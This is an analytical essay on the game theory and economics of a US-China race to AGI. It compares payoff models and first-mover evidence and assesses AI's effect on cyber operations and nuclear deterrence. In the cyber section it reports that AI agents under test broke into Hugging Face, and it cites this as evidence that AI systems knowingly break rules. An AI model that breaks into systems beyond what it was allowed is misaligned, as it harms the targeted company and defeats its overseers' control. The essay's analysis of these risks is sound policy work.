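In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a prisoner's dilemma and change one payoff at a time. They stress that only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Version | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The argument for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Mutual racing is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
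| Cooperation makes mutual restraint more valuable | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

P falls from 2 to 1 because a race increases many risks at once. Making AI systems do what their developers intend would reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but it would not stop a dictator from misusing AI, a rival from starting a preventive war, or people from gradually handing control to machines because their competitors are doing the same. Laws and treaties against these dangers take time, and better AI can speed them up only so much.

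Racing also undermines technical safety research. A test that finds a model dangerous is of little use if the developer won't stop for fear of falling behind. And if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Safety researchers do need the most capable systems to work on, as people who favor speed often argue, but they also need time to study them.

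T falls from 4 to 3 because the first country to build AGI may not get a decisive strategic advantage. It might have to be many generations ahead to get one, and its rivals could steal or copy its models or sabotage its data centres.

Neither change produces a stag hunt. After the first, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. After the second, T and R are equal, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer dominant. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The game becomes a stag hunt only when R rises from 3 to 5, which represents the benefits of cooperation and perhaps of deterrence.

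This makes the argument partly circular. Some of the increase in R comes from joint safety work and enforceable agreements, most of which don't exist yet. The last row describes a game governments could create, not necessarily the one they are playing now. But the second row probably understates the danger of racing alone. If one hurried programme is also dangerous, T should fall along with P.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also thought that people underestimate what both sides could gain by working together. They contrasted AI with a contest over something that only one side can have, because one person's use of an AI model does not stop someone else from using it, although its owner can shut people out. For example, anyone can run the open models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whereas OpenAI has excluded users in China. They concluded that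 AI competition is closer to a stag hunt, in which the reward for cooperating is shared commercial growth and fewer dangerous misunderstandings.

This is a good argument against treating all AI trade as a loss for one side, but it is less convincing for security. Two countries can use the same software, but they can't both have a military lead over each other. Knowing whether a product can be shared also isn't enough to determine whether T is greater than R, and Babic and Wong give no payoffs that would settle it.

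### Does racing make rivals race?

The games so far assume that neither country's choice affects the other's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this leaves out one of the main drawbacks of racing, which is that a country that races may convince its rival that it has to race too. A country that races because it believes a race is inevitable could therefore cause one.

Under their payoffs, American restraint would need a much larger effect on China to be worthwhile in a prisoner's dilemma than in a stag hunt. Suppose that China is 90 percent likely to race if the United States does. With the original prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the United States can expect 2.2 from racing (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4), so holding back is better only if it reduces the probability that China races to below 27 percent. With the final stag hunt payoffs, it can expect only 1.2 from racing, so holding back is better if that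 probability falls below 76 percent.

For any of this to work, China would have to see the United States holding back, believe that it would continue, and respond before either country had won. China would also have to be open to influence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race no matter what, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. In 2025, they saw relatively little government investment in the most advanced models, researchers still moving between countries, and many strong models available for anyone to download. They took this as evidence that a true race to AGI had not begun. But such evidence quickly goes out of date, and a defender of racing could accept it and still expect China to start racing as soon as AGI looked close.

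### When one racer is safer than two

A country gains nothing by holding back alone in the RAND model, because one racer is as dangerous as two. This can change if two racers are more dangerous than one. In the earlier variation on that model, racing adds 12 to a country's payoff at its rival's expense. When the danger lowered each country's payoff by 5 with one racer and by 20 with two, the payoffs were T 77, R 70, S 53 and P 50, which is a game of chicken. The 5 and 20 are only illustrative, since nobody has measured these effects.

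If China is certain to race, the United States gets 50 by racing and 53 by holding back. By holding back, it loses 12 because China is more likely to win, but it avoids 15 in added danger. In this example, the claim that China will never stop supports holding back.

Which game this is depends on how the cost added by the first racer and the cost added by the second each compare with 12.

| | Second racer adds less than 12 | Second racer adds more than 12 |
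|---|---|---|
| **First racer adds less than 12** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **First racer adds more than 12** | Stag hunt | Holding back is dominant |

A second racer might add danger in several ways. Each country may cut precautions because it can see the other close behind, as in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. A preventive war becomes more likely if both countries seek dominance. And the country that loses the race might still finish its own AI and lose control of it. In a reply to readers of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author acknowledged that this last possibility could make a mutual pause the only equilibrium.

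If the two programmes carry independent risks, the game is unlikely to be chicken. Suppose each country would lose 500 in a disaster. If each programme has a 1 percent chance of causing one, the first racer adds 5 to each country's expected loss and the second adds just under 5, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If each has a 4 percent chance, the first adds 20 and the second about 19, and holding back is dominant. For the game to be chicken, the second racer has to add more danger than the first. This could happen if competition makes both countries careless.

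Chicken is also dangerous, because each country has a reason to look as though it will never slow down. In this example, a country should race if it thinks its rival is more than 30 percent likely to hold back. If both countries are unsure and randomise so that neither can gain by changing strategy, each races 70 percent of the time. Both then race in 49 percent of cases, the worst outcome for both.

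An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes the opposite view. It describes a "suicide region" in which the United States and China both know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. According to the article, ignoring the risk is rational because the risk is shared while the winner keeps the prize. But a disaster is just as bad for a country when others suffer too. Ignoring the risk makes sense only if the country's own racing adds little to it, as in the left-hand column of the table, or if the country cares a great deal about its position relative to its rival.

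### Could self-interest lead to a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which pausing can be the best choice whatever the rival does. The model assumes that the winner takes all, so a country gets 1 if it wins the race to superintelligence safely and 0 if its rival does. If the winner loses control of its AI, both countries lose C. A winner that raced loses control 15 percent of the time, but a winner that paused never does.

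The danger therefore depends on who wins. A country that pauses while an equally capable rival races still wins about 18 percent of the time, and everyone is then safe. If C is large enough, that 18 percent chance of safety is worth more to the country than the better chance of winning it would have by racing.

The table shows the values of C for which each result is an equilibrium, using Roussel and colleagues' formulas and the lowest level of uncertainty they plotted.

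| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Only a mutual race | Either a mutual race or a mutual pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Only a mutual pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no leader) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A country with a large lead can pause first and still be likely to win. In the last row, the leader has a 62 percent chance of winning if it pauses and the follower races. The follower is harder to persuade to pause because it has more to gain by rushing.

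The table also partly supports both sides of a disagreement about close races. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is. Roussel and colleagues wrote that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the countries are neck and neck. With equal rivals, a mutual pause becomes possible at a lower C than when one has a modest lead (1.6 instead of 2.8). But a mutual race also remains possible up to a much higher C (8.9 instead of 4.3), so equal rivals depend more on trust.

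If a disaster is 20 times as bad as winning is good, every row of the table leads to a pause. Many people would consider human extinction at least that bad. But the result depends on generous assumptions about pausing. Roussel and colleagues describe it as a temporary halt, yet in the model a country that has halted can still win. If it could not beat a racing country, racing would always be the best reply to racing, and a high C could at most produce a stag hunt. The model also assumes that pausing removes all the danger and that somebody eventually builds a safe superintelligence, so neither country has to give up the benefits for good.

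The 15 percent figure is uncertain too. Roussel and colleagues based it on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Those surveys asked about advanced AI in general, but the model depends on how much danger a race adds compared with a pause.

### Leaders who don't see the danger

These models describe what governments should do if they accept certain risks. A leader who thinks the risk is close to zero is still in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, and will race. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a 2026 post by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, explains the moratorium model to general readers and treats whether its conditions are met today as a separate question.

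Roussel and colleagues argued that concern about AI's risks is growing. They cited a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause. They also cited the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI, and the safety institutes that governments then set up. This is good evidence that governments know about the danger, but weaker evidence that they would give up a lead to avoid it. The White House plan of July 2025 still opened by describing a race for dominance.

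The two governments may also have different payoffs. Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China would not accept a deal that kept it permanently in second place. The RAND model does not account for this problem because it gives each country an even chance of winning if both hold back.

Suppose instead that the United States would win 80 percent of the time if both countries held back. As before, first place is worth 100, second place is worth 40, and racing lowers both countries' payoffs by 20. If China holds back, the United States can raise its chance of winning by at most 20 percentage points by racing. That gain is worth 12, less than the 20 it would lose by racing, so it would rather hold back. Now suppose that China could raise its own chance from 20 to 60 percent by racing while the United States held back. That gain is worth 24, so China would race.

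In this example the United States is in a stag hunt and China is in a prisoner's dilemma. China will race, and if one racer is as dangerous as two, the United States will race too. If second place were worth 60 instead of 40, China would gain only 16 by racing and lose 20, so it would hold back as long as the United States did.

### A stag hunt can still end in a race

Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. But a country can choose only its own restraint, and in a stag hunt that choice depends on what it expects the other side to do. Wagman (2026) wrote in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint requires each side to have enough confidence that the other is also constrained.

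The amount of confidence varies a great deal between the examples.

| Example | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman, payoff table | 11% |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal rivals, C = 5 | 20% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, final payoffs | 33% |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, 20% risk | 44% |
| Abraham and colleagues, example with c = 20 | 60% |
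| Katzke and Futerman, American decision to build | 90% |

Even if the AI race is a stag hunt, cooperation could be easy or hard, depending on how much trust it requires. If the required trust is 11 percent, two suspicious governments could both hold back, but at 90 percent even friendly ones might not. These figures come from mostly illustrative payoffs, so none is an estimate of how much trust Washington and Beijing need.

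Gewirtz and Sheehan (September 2026) judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither the United States nor China was ready to slow down, but that the two still had plenty to discuss. In a stag hunt, discussions can help if they give each side better reasons to expect restraint from the other. Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments could constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. In a prisoner's dilemma, such checks work only if a country caught cheating loses more than it gained.

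### How to tell the games apart

A race between two countries doesn't show which game they are in. Both race in a prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock, and in a stag hunt without trust. In chicken, both may race because each expects the other to give way.

Statements about the countries' motives can also mislead. In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) called military AI a prisoner's dilemma because both countries would be safer with restraint, but each speeds up for fear of falling victim to the other. That fear exists in a stag hunt too. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if each country would also speed up when it knew its rival had stopped. Root also began his RAND analysis with a prisoner's dilemma, in which the countries sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. That result follows from the payoffs he started with,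 so it isn't evidence that those payoffs are correct.

To identify the game, an adviser would need to know:

- **How much danger one racer adds, compared with what it gains.** This separates a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt.
- **How much danger a second racer adds.** If this is more than the second racer gains, holding back alone is the best reply to a rival that races.
- **What happens if both hold back.** A permanent ban, a temporary pause and slower development with a fixed order of finish are worth different amounts, especially to the country in second place.
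- **What each government believes about all of this.** A real danger won't restrain a leader who doesn't believe in it.
- **Whether one country's choice changes the other's.** If it does, restraint may be worthwhile even in some prisoner's dilemmas.

A government would reveal more about its motives when it felt safe than in a close race. If the United States believed it was years ahead and used some of that time for precautions, this would suggest fear had been driving it. If it kept going as fast as possible, it would either see little danger in racing or want the largest lead it could get. Beijing could learn from which of these happened, and Washington could learn the same from how China behaved in any area where China was ahead.

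## What would being first bring economically?

The gain from winning the race is the difference between the value of coming first and the value of coming second. That difference could be small even if coming first were enormously valuable, because the loser can adopt the winner's AGI. Many countries that did not invent the electric motor got rich by using it.

B could even be larger than A, because a follower can avoid the pioneer's costs and mistakes. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but don't model it. In their formulas, if B is larger than A, holding back is the best choice whatever the rival does, since racing only raises a country's chance of getting the smaller prize. B would be larger overall only if the economic drawbacks of going first outweighed any military advantage.

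### How other pioneers fared

Much of the research on pioneering companies follows Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), which identified three ways for a pioneer to keep its advantage: a lead in technology, control of scarce inputs, and customers who would find it hard to switch. They later added network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. Followers have advantages too. They can use what the pioneer paid to discover, wait until it is clear what works, enter when the technology changes, and exploit the pioneer's reluctance to abandon old products.

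In a 2012 handbook chapter, Lieberman and Montgomery, in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, advised readers to be suspicious of anyone who claims a first-mover advantage without naming the mechanism behind it. They also collected evidence on how pioneers had done:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Do pioneers sell more? | Among money market funds, the first had an average market share of 29%, the second 19% and the third 6% |
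| Do they earn more? | Yes for the first 12 to 14 years, after which followers tended to earn more |
| Do they survive? | In 36 product categories, 47% of pioneers failed, compared with 8% of early market leaders |
| What does imitation cost? | About 65% of what the pioneer spent |
| How quickly do rivals arrive? | After about 33 years at the start of the twentieth century, and 3.4 years for products introduced in 1967–86 |

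Some of these results are disputed. The study of 36 categories counted Xerox, which pioneered the plain-paper copier, as a late entrant to the copier business. The evidence favouring pioneers also depends heavily on market share. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip* describes a 1997 study that set aside market share and some other doubtful methods, and found no advantage to being first. Lieberman himself concludes that "on balance, first-movers don't do well".

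Pioneers do best when a technology changes slowly. They are easier to overtake when products improve quickly and customers broadly agree on which products are better, which describes AI models fairly well. In European mobile telephony, the pioneers of the second generation lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

This evidence is about companies, though, and a country can stay ahead while its companies replace one another. Google, Microsoft and Facebook all entered their markets after others, but all three are American. The research is therefore a better guide to whether OpenAI will beat Anthropic than to whether the United States will beat China.

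### What could make an AI lead last?

A pioneer in AI learns by training models and seeing how customers use them. It can keep some of what it learns secret, but engineers change jobs, researchers publish, and rivals can study any model on sale. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also makes copying cheaper. Followers benefit from general progress too. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. If those methods spread, a follower that arrives a year later needs about a third of the computing power to get the same result.

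Scarce inputs protect an early lead more firmly. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that five American technology companies raised their capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 exceed $800 billion. A one-gigawatt data centre campus costs about $41 billion, and suitable sites with reliable power are hard to find.

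Anthropic's accounts show that arriving late is expensive. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company told investors computing power bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than power under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A buyer that large can leave less computing power for others. But chips age quickly, so today's largest buyer has to keep buying them.

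American companies also dominate the business of renting out computing power. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held a little over 60 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025. These companies earn revenue even when their customers run somebody else's model. The United States also designs most of the leading AI chips, but it relies on factories in Asia to make them, so it does not fully control the supply.

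Switching between AI companies is easy for people who type questions into a chatbot and for many software developers. Routing services such as OpenRouter let a customer send the same request to different companies' models. Switching is harder for a business that has connected AI agents to its records, tested them and trained its staff to use them, and it may become harder still as agents take over longer tasks.

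Network effects are also fairly weak so far. Unlike a telephone, which is useless if nobody else has one, a model can write a contract just as well if nobody else uses it. Developers do build tools around popular models, and the White House hopes to set technical standards that favour American companies. Such tools and standards could give a more durable advantage than the models themselves. But network effects don't reliably protect pioneers. In one study of 45 products that Lieberman and Montgomery describe, network effects shortened the average pioneer's survival, though they helped large pioneers and those with more radical products.

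### Revenue in 2026

OpenAI created the mass market for chatbots when it released ChatGPT in late 2022. Less than four years later, in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
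| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth between the two quarters | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 15% | −109% |

The comparison is rough because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. The margins also leave out certain costs, and with those included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million.

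The two companies' fortunes have changed quickly. In October, OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue for September was $20 billion below the $70 billion it had previously indicated, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). A month later, The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI had regained momentum through new models, price cuts and AI agents, while Anthropic's growth had begun to slow.

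This is expected in a market where a better or cheaper product attracts customers within months. It is evidence against the idea that one company can get ahead and stay there. It is weaker evidence about countries, because both companies are American and the United States gets the tax revenue and jobs whichever one leads.

Demand is certainly real. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was only $1.4 billion a year earlier. But OpenAI still spends about $2.09 for every dollar it takes in, even on the adjusted figures, so high revenue has not yet produced a high return on being first.

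### Falling prices and open models

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. The table shows some list prices from the summer of 2026, taken from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, and from 凤凰网科技.

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $5.00 | $30.00 |
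| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, after a 20% cut | $2.00 | $12.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, June | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from 30 July | $0.20 | $1.20 |

OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80 percent about a month after announcing the model. Woolf noted that without the cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Terra's new price was below that of Kimi K3. In June, Caixin's *AI巨头出现“降价潮” AI应用或向更低成本模式转变* (2026) had reported that large companies and start-ups were unhappy about rising AI bills and were turning to cheaper models, some of them Chinese.

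American companies were also undercutting each other. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other (Nolan, *What AI slowdown?*, 2026). By October, OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026).

The price war has not yet taken away the leaders' profits at the top of the market. 凤凰网科技 noted that OpenAI did not lower the price of its strongest model during the summer price cuts, and charged more for a faster version. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which is under 4 percent of its third-quarter revenue. A company can still charge a premium as long as it keeps producing the best model.

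Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit that premium, though their use in the United States is still low. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6 percent of consumers who used AI used open models, and spending data in which fewer than 6 percent of businesses paid for the platforms associated with them. But open models had recently gained a lot of market share on the low-cost routing services. Those services attract sophisticated customers who use AI heavily, so their choices may be an early sign of what others will do.

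Cheap models raise B for the country in second place. A hospital in Lyon or a factory in Shenzhen gets most of the benefit of AI by using it, and pays less for it each year. Catalini and colleagues expect the price of AI work to keep falling until it approaches the cost of the computing power behind it. They think profits will then move to whatever remains scarce, such as people who can check the work and companies willing to accept liability for it. A country could have these without having trained the best model.

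### Ding's argument that spreading a technology matters more

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding made the historical case for this view in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argued that the country that gains most from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, is the one that spreads them most widely, rather than the one that dominates a new industry early and collects the profits while others catch up, as the usual account has it. These technologies raise productivity in many industries, but only over decades, as businesses reorganise around them. Spreading them takes many ordinary engineers who can adapt them to local uses, not just a few brilliant inventors.

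One of his cases is the rivalry between the United States and Germany before the First World War. Germany dominated the most scientific industry of the time, and its companies made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes in 1913. The United States lagged in chemistry but was better at spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts, first from firearms to sewing machines and later to bicycles and cars. Its colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers to do this work.

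The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates show what happened to output per person, here as a percentage of Britain's:

| | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 77% | 108% |
| Germany | 58% | 74% |

Germany gained on Britain, but the United States overtook Britain and widened its lead over Germany. Germany's dominance in chemicals was clearly not enough to win. It is less clear from this case why the Americans did so well, because they also had a huge domestic market, cheap land and abundant natural resources.

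AI fits the standard description of a general-purpose technology, which Carollo and colleagues say spreads widely, leads to further inventions, and keeps improving. But AI could weaken Ding's argument if it becomes good enough to do the adapting itself. A country with few engineers could then use AI agents to adapt the technology to its factories and offices, and access to the best agents would matter more.

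### Who uses AI most?

If Ding is right, adoption is a better measure of economic success than the strength of a country's best model. The available surveys don't show the United States with a large lead in adoption.

An American survey associated with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that about 55 percent of adults under 65 were using generative AI in August 2025. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that about 33 percent of people aged 16 to 74 had used it in 2025. In China, the official internet research centre counted 515 million users in June 2025, about twice as many as six months earlier. They made up 36.5 percent of the population, including children and the elderly.

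Eurostat found that 20 percent of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. The US Census Bureau's figure was about 10 percent in September 2025, but its survey included very small companies and asked specifically about using AI to produce goods or services. When the bureau broadened the question later that year, the figure rose to more than 15 percent. Such differences in wording could easily explain Europe's apparent lead.

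None of these surveys measures how much work AI does. They count a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe as a user, just as they count a company that has automated half its accounts department. Carollo and colleagues found that even in the United States, most companies were using AI lightly or not at all in mid-2026. The surveys do show that a country can adopt AI quickly without leading in it. China doubled its number of users in half a year while relying mainly on its own models.

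### What AI has added to the American economy

The United States is spending more on AI than anyone else, so its economy should show the benefits first. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used a Federal Reserve model to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. He found that by the third quarter of 2026, construction and equipment had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage point. Including the accompanying stock market boom, which encourages people to spend, the effects were about 0.6 percent and 0.3 percentage point.

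These numbers are small because the United States imports most of the equipment. Spending on data centres and the computers in them had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. About 1 percentage point of that went on imports, which add to other countries' output. Furman estimated that the effect on GDP would reach about 0.45 percent by the end of 2028 if spending settled at the level expected for the end of 2026, and about 0.7 percent if it kept growing.

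The estimates cover only the demand that the boom creates, not any productivity gained by using AI. Furman saw signs of such gains but called them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues likewise thought the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly had older causes. Furman also warned in *What If?* that the Fed's model tends to show small responses and can understate them.

So far, the leading country has gained a construction boom, a stock market boom and a small amount of extra productivity. We could learn little about A − B from even a much larger construction boom, because a country in second place can build data centres too.

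### How large is the economic gap?

A rough estimate of A − B has to include the winner's profits from selling AI and the extra output it gets by using AI sooner.

The combined adjusted results of Anthropic and OpenAI still show a loss, but investors expect much better. In November 2026, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion. Together that is about 8 percent of a year's American GDP. If investors expect a return of 5 percent a year, that is about $130 billion annually, or 0.4 percent of GDP. This figure may understate the gain from being first because it leaves out chip makers and cloud companies. It may also overstate the gain because it counts the full value of both companies, while a country in second place would have valuable AI companies too.

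The benefit of using AI sooner depends on how quickly its use spreads in each country. Suppose that AI eventually raises output by 10 percent, that its use grows steadily until then, and that the follower starts six months late. These numbers are invented to illustrate how starting earlier compares with spreading AI faster.

| Country | Years from start to full use | Extra output over ten years, as a share of one year's GDP |
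|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 50% |
| Follower that adopts at the same speed | 10 | 45% |
| Follower that adopts faster | 8 | 55% |

A six-month delay costs the follower a total of 5 percent of one year's GDP. If the follower completes the change in eight years instead of ten, it comes out ahead of the leader despite starting late.

With equal adoption speeds, adding ten years of profits at 0.4 percent gives an economic A − B of about 9 percent of one year's GDP, or roughly $300 billion a year for a decade. That is a lot of money, but not enough to dominate another large economy. It also looks small compared with the dangers in the RAND model. If racing raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent, its expected gain is a fifth of A − B, or 1.8 percent of a year's GDP. If racing also made a disaster that destroyed a full year's GDP 1.8 percentage points more likely, the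 expected loss would cancel that gain.

The estimate relies on stock market valuations and an assumed lead, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. But the economic prize alone would justify a dangerous race only if the estimate were far too low or the future looked very different from 2026.

### If AI takes over AI research

The strongest reason to expect a different future is that AI might do all the work of improving AI. Followers usually catch up because copying is faster than inventing. If the leader's AI produced the next advance before rivals could copy the last one, the lead would grow. Samsung did something similar in memory chips, where it was first with one generation after another and used the high profits it earned before competitors arrived to pay for the next. An AI company could use its AI's research ability, as well as its profits, to develop the next generation.

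Profits would also be far larger than the estimate above if AI could do almost any office job. Companies now sell AI mostly as a kind of software, but such a system would compete for the money that employers spend on wages, which make up more than half of national income in most rich countries.

B might fall at the same time. The claims here about cheap adoption depend on the follower being able to buy, copy or download a model nearly as good as the leader's. A company whose best system was speeding up its own research might prefer to keep that system private, and its government might insist on it. The follower would still have older models, but the gap between those and the private ones could widen every month.

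Full automation would not guarantee such a gap. If two or three companies automated their research at about the same time, competition could push prices down towards the cost of computing power, as Catalini and colleagues expect, and most of the gains would go to customers. The leader would still need chips, electricity and time to run experiments. AI already speeds up parts of AI research, yet prices fell sharply in 2026 and a different company took the lead in revenue. A large and lasting economic advantage therefore depends on the leader automating the rest of AI research well before its rivals do.

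## What would being first bring militarily and strategically?

A country that comes second economically can still grow richer by using AI invented elsewhere. Coming second militarily could be much worse, because military strength is relative. Some advocates of racing expect the first country to build very advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this strictly, as the ability to get one's way through every kind of power and to keep that position indefinitely.

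If such an advantage is possible, second place may be worth almost nothing, and the gap between A and B in the RAND model is very large. If it isn't possible, the winner only gets better weapons for a while, which is a much weaker reason to accept a dangerous race.

An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes the extreme case of a first-mover advantage as a "wonder weapon" that could override an enemy's cyber defences, disable its command systems and outperform everything else the enemy had. No such weapon exists, and whether one could depends on what AI can do for cyber operations, weapons research and intelligence, and on whether those capabilities could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

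### Cyber operations, weapons research and intelligence

The evidence is strongest for cyber operations. Claude Mythos has already found software flaws that people had missed for years. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the break-in in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules, but it is also evidence that they can attack a real company.

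Paralysing an army would be much harder. Armed forces can keep their most important networks separate from the internet, and an attack that switches off a radio link doesn't destroy it. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thought that if both sides had AI tools for such attacks, commanders would hesitate to start any complex operation because they couldn't be sure their own systems hadn't been compromised. It would be far more dangerous if one side could protect its own systems and disable the other's, but Fearon did not know whether this was realistic.

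New technology can change wars. Fearon, for example, credits the early use of drones with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. AI has already made great progress on well-defined research problems such as predicting how proteins fold. It might also speed up nearly all research at once, including weapons research, but that is conjecture. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which more than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. This is informed opinion about research, and armies would still have to build whatever AI invented and learn to use it.

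Better intelligence could help armed forces find targets faster and hit them more accurately. But AI can't use information it doesn't have. Fearon pointed out that if a general chose a route by tossing a coin in private, no AI could predict it before the order went out. Forecasting whether a particular war will escalate is also hard, because there are few comparable cases to learn from. Most military secrets aren't random like the coin toss, though. A missile launcher, for example, has a physical location, and it may leave tracks or give off heat.

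### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Advantages like these might let a country win a conventional war sooner, but it still couldn't safely invade a country that could destroy its cities in response. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion, and the United States has not been able to pressure it into giving them up.

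Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the stakes of AI competition depend on whether this kind of deterrence survives. Rodriguez, who interviewed them, listed three ways AI might end it. The table lists these alongside the obstacles and countermeasures Fearon described.

| How AI might end deterrence | What would have to work | What the defender could do |
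|---|---|---|
| Destroying every nuclear weapon first | Finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stocks, and hitting them all at about the same time | Use decoys, keep bombers in the air, hide submarines in large lakes |
| Disabling the command system | Getting into isolated networks and keeping them down until a strike is over | Isolate the networks more strictly, use printed random codes |
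| Stopping the missiles | Intercepting almost every warhead, including those that change course unpredictably | Build more missiles and decoys, use nuclear torpedoes, smuggle bombs into the attacker's country |

Even an attacker with a very high chance of destroying each of a country's nuclear weapons can be likely to miss at least one. Suppose the country has 100 weapons in separate places, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker will destroy all 100 only 37 percent of the time. To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99 percent chance against each one. Disabling a shared command network could improve these odds by stopping many weapons at once, but nobody could rehearse the whole operation beforehand.

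Fearon concluded that AI was unlikely to give a government enough confidence to try. His argument is convincing for a defender with time to adapt, but nuclear forces change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, which the navy began building in 2020 and plans to finish in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI greatly sped up research, an attacker might find a weakness years before the defender could fix it. The interview summary *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* calls such periods "windows of vulnerability". A government that believed it was in one, even wrongly, might be quicker to launch in a crisis.

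Rendall and colleagues think that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would hold, but it is not evidence that deterrence would fail. The same reasoning could justify fear of almost any imaginary weapon.

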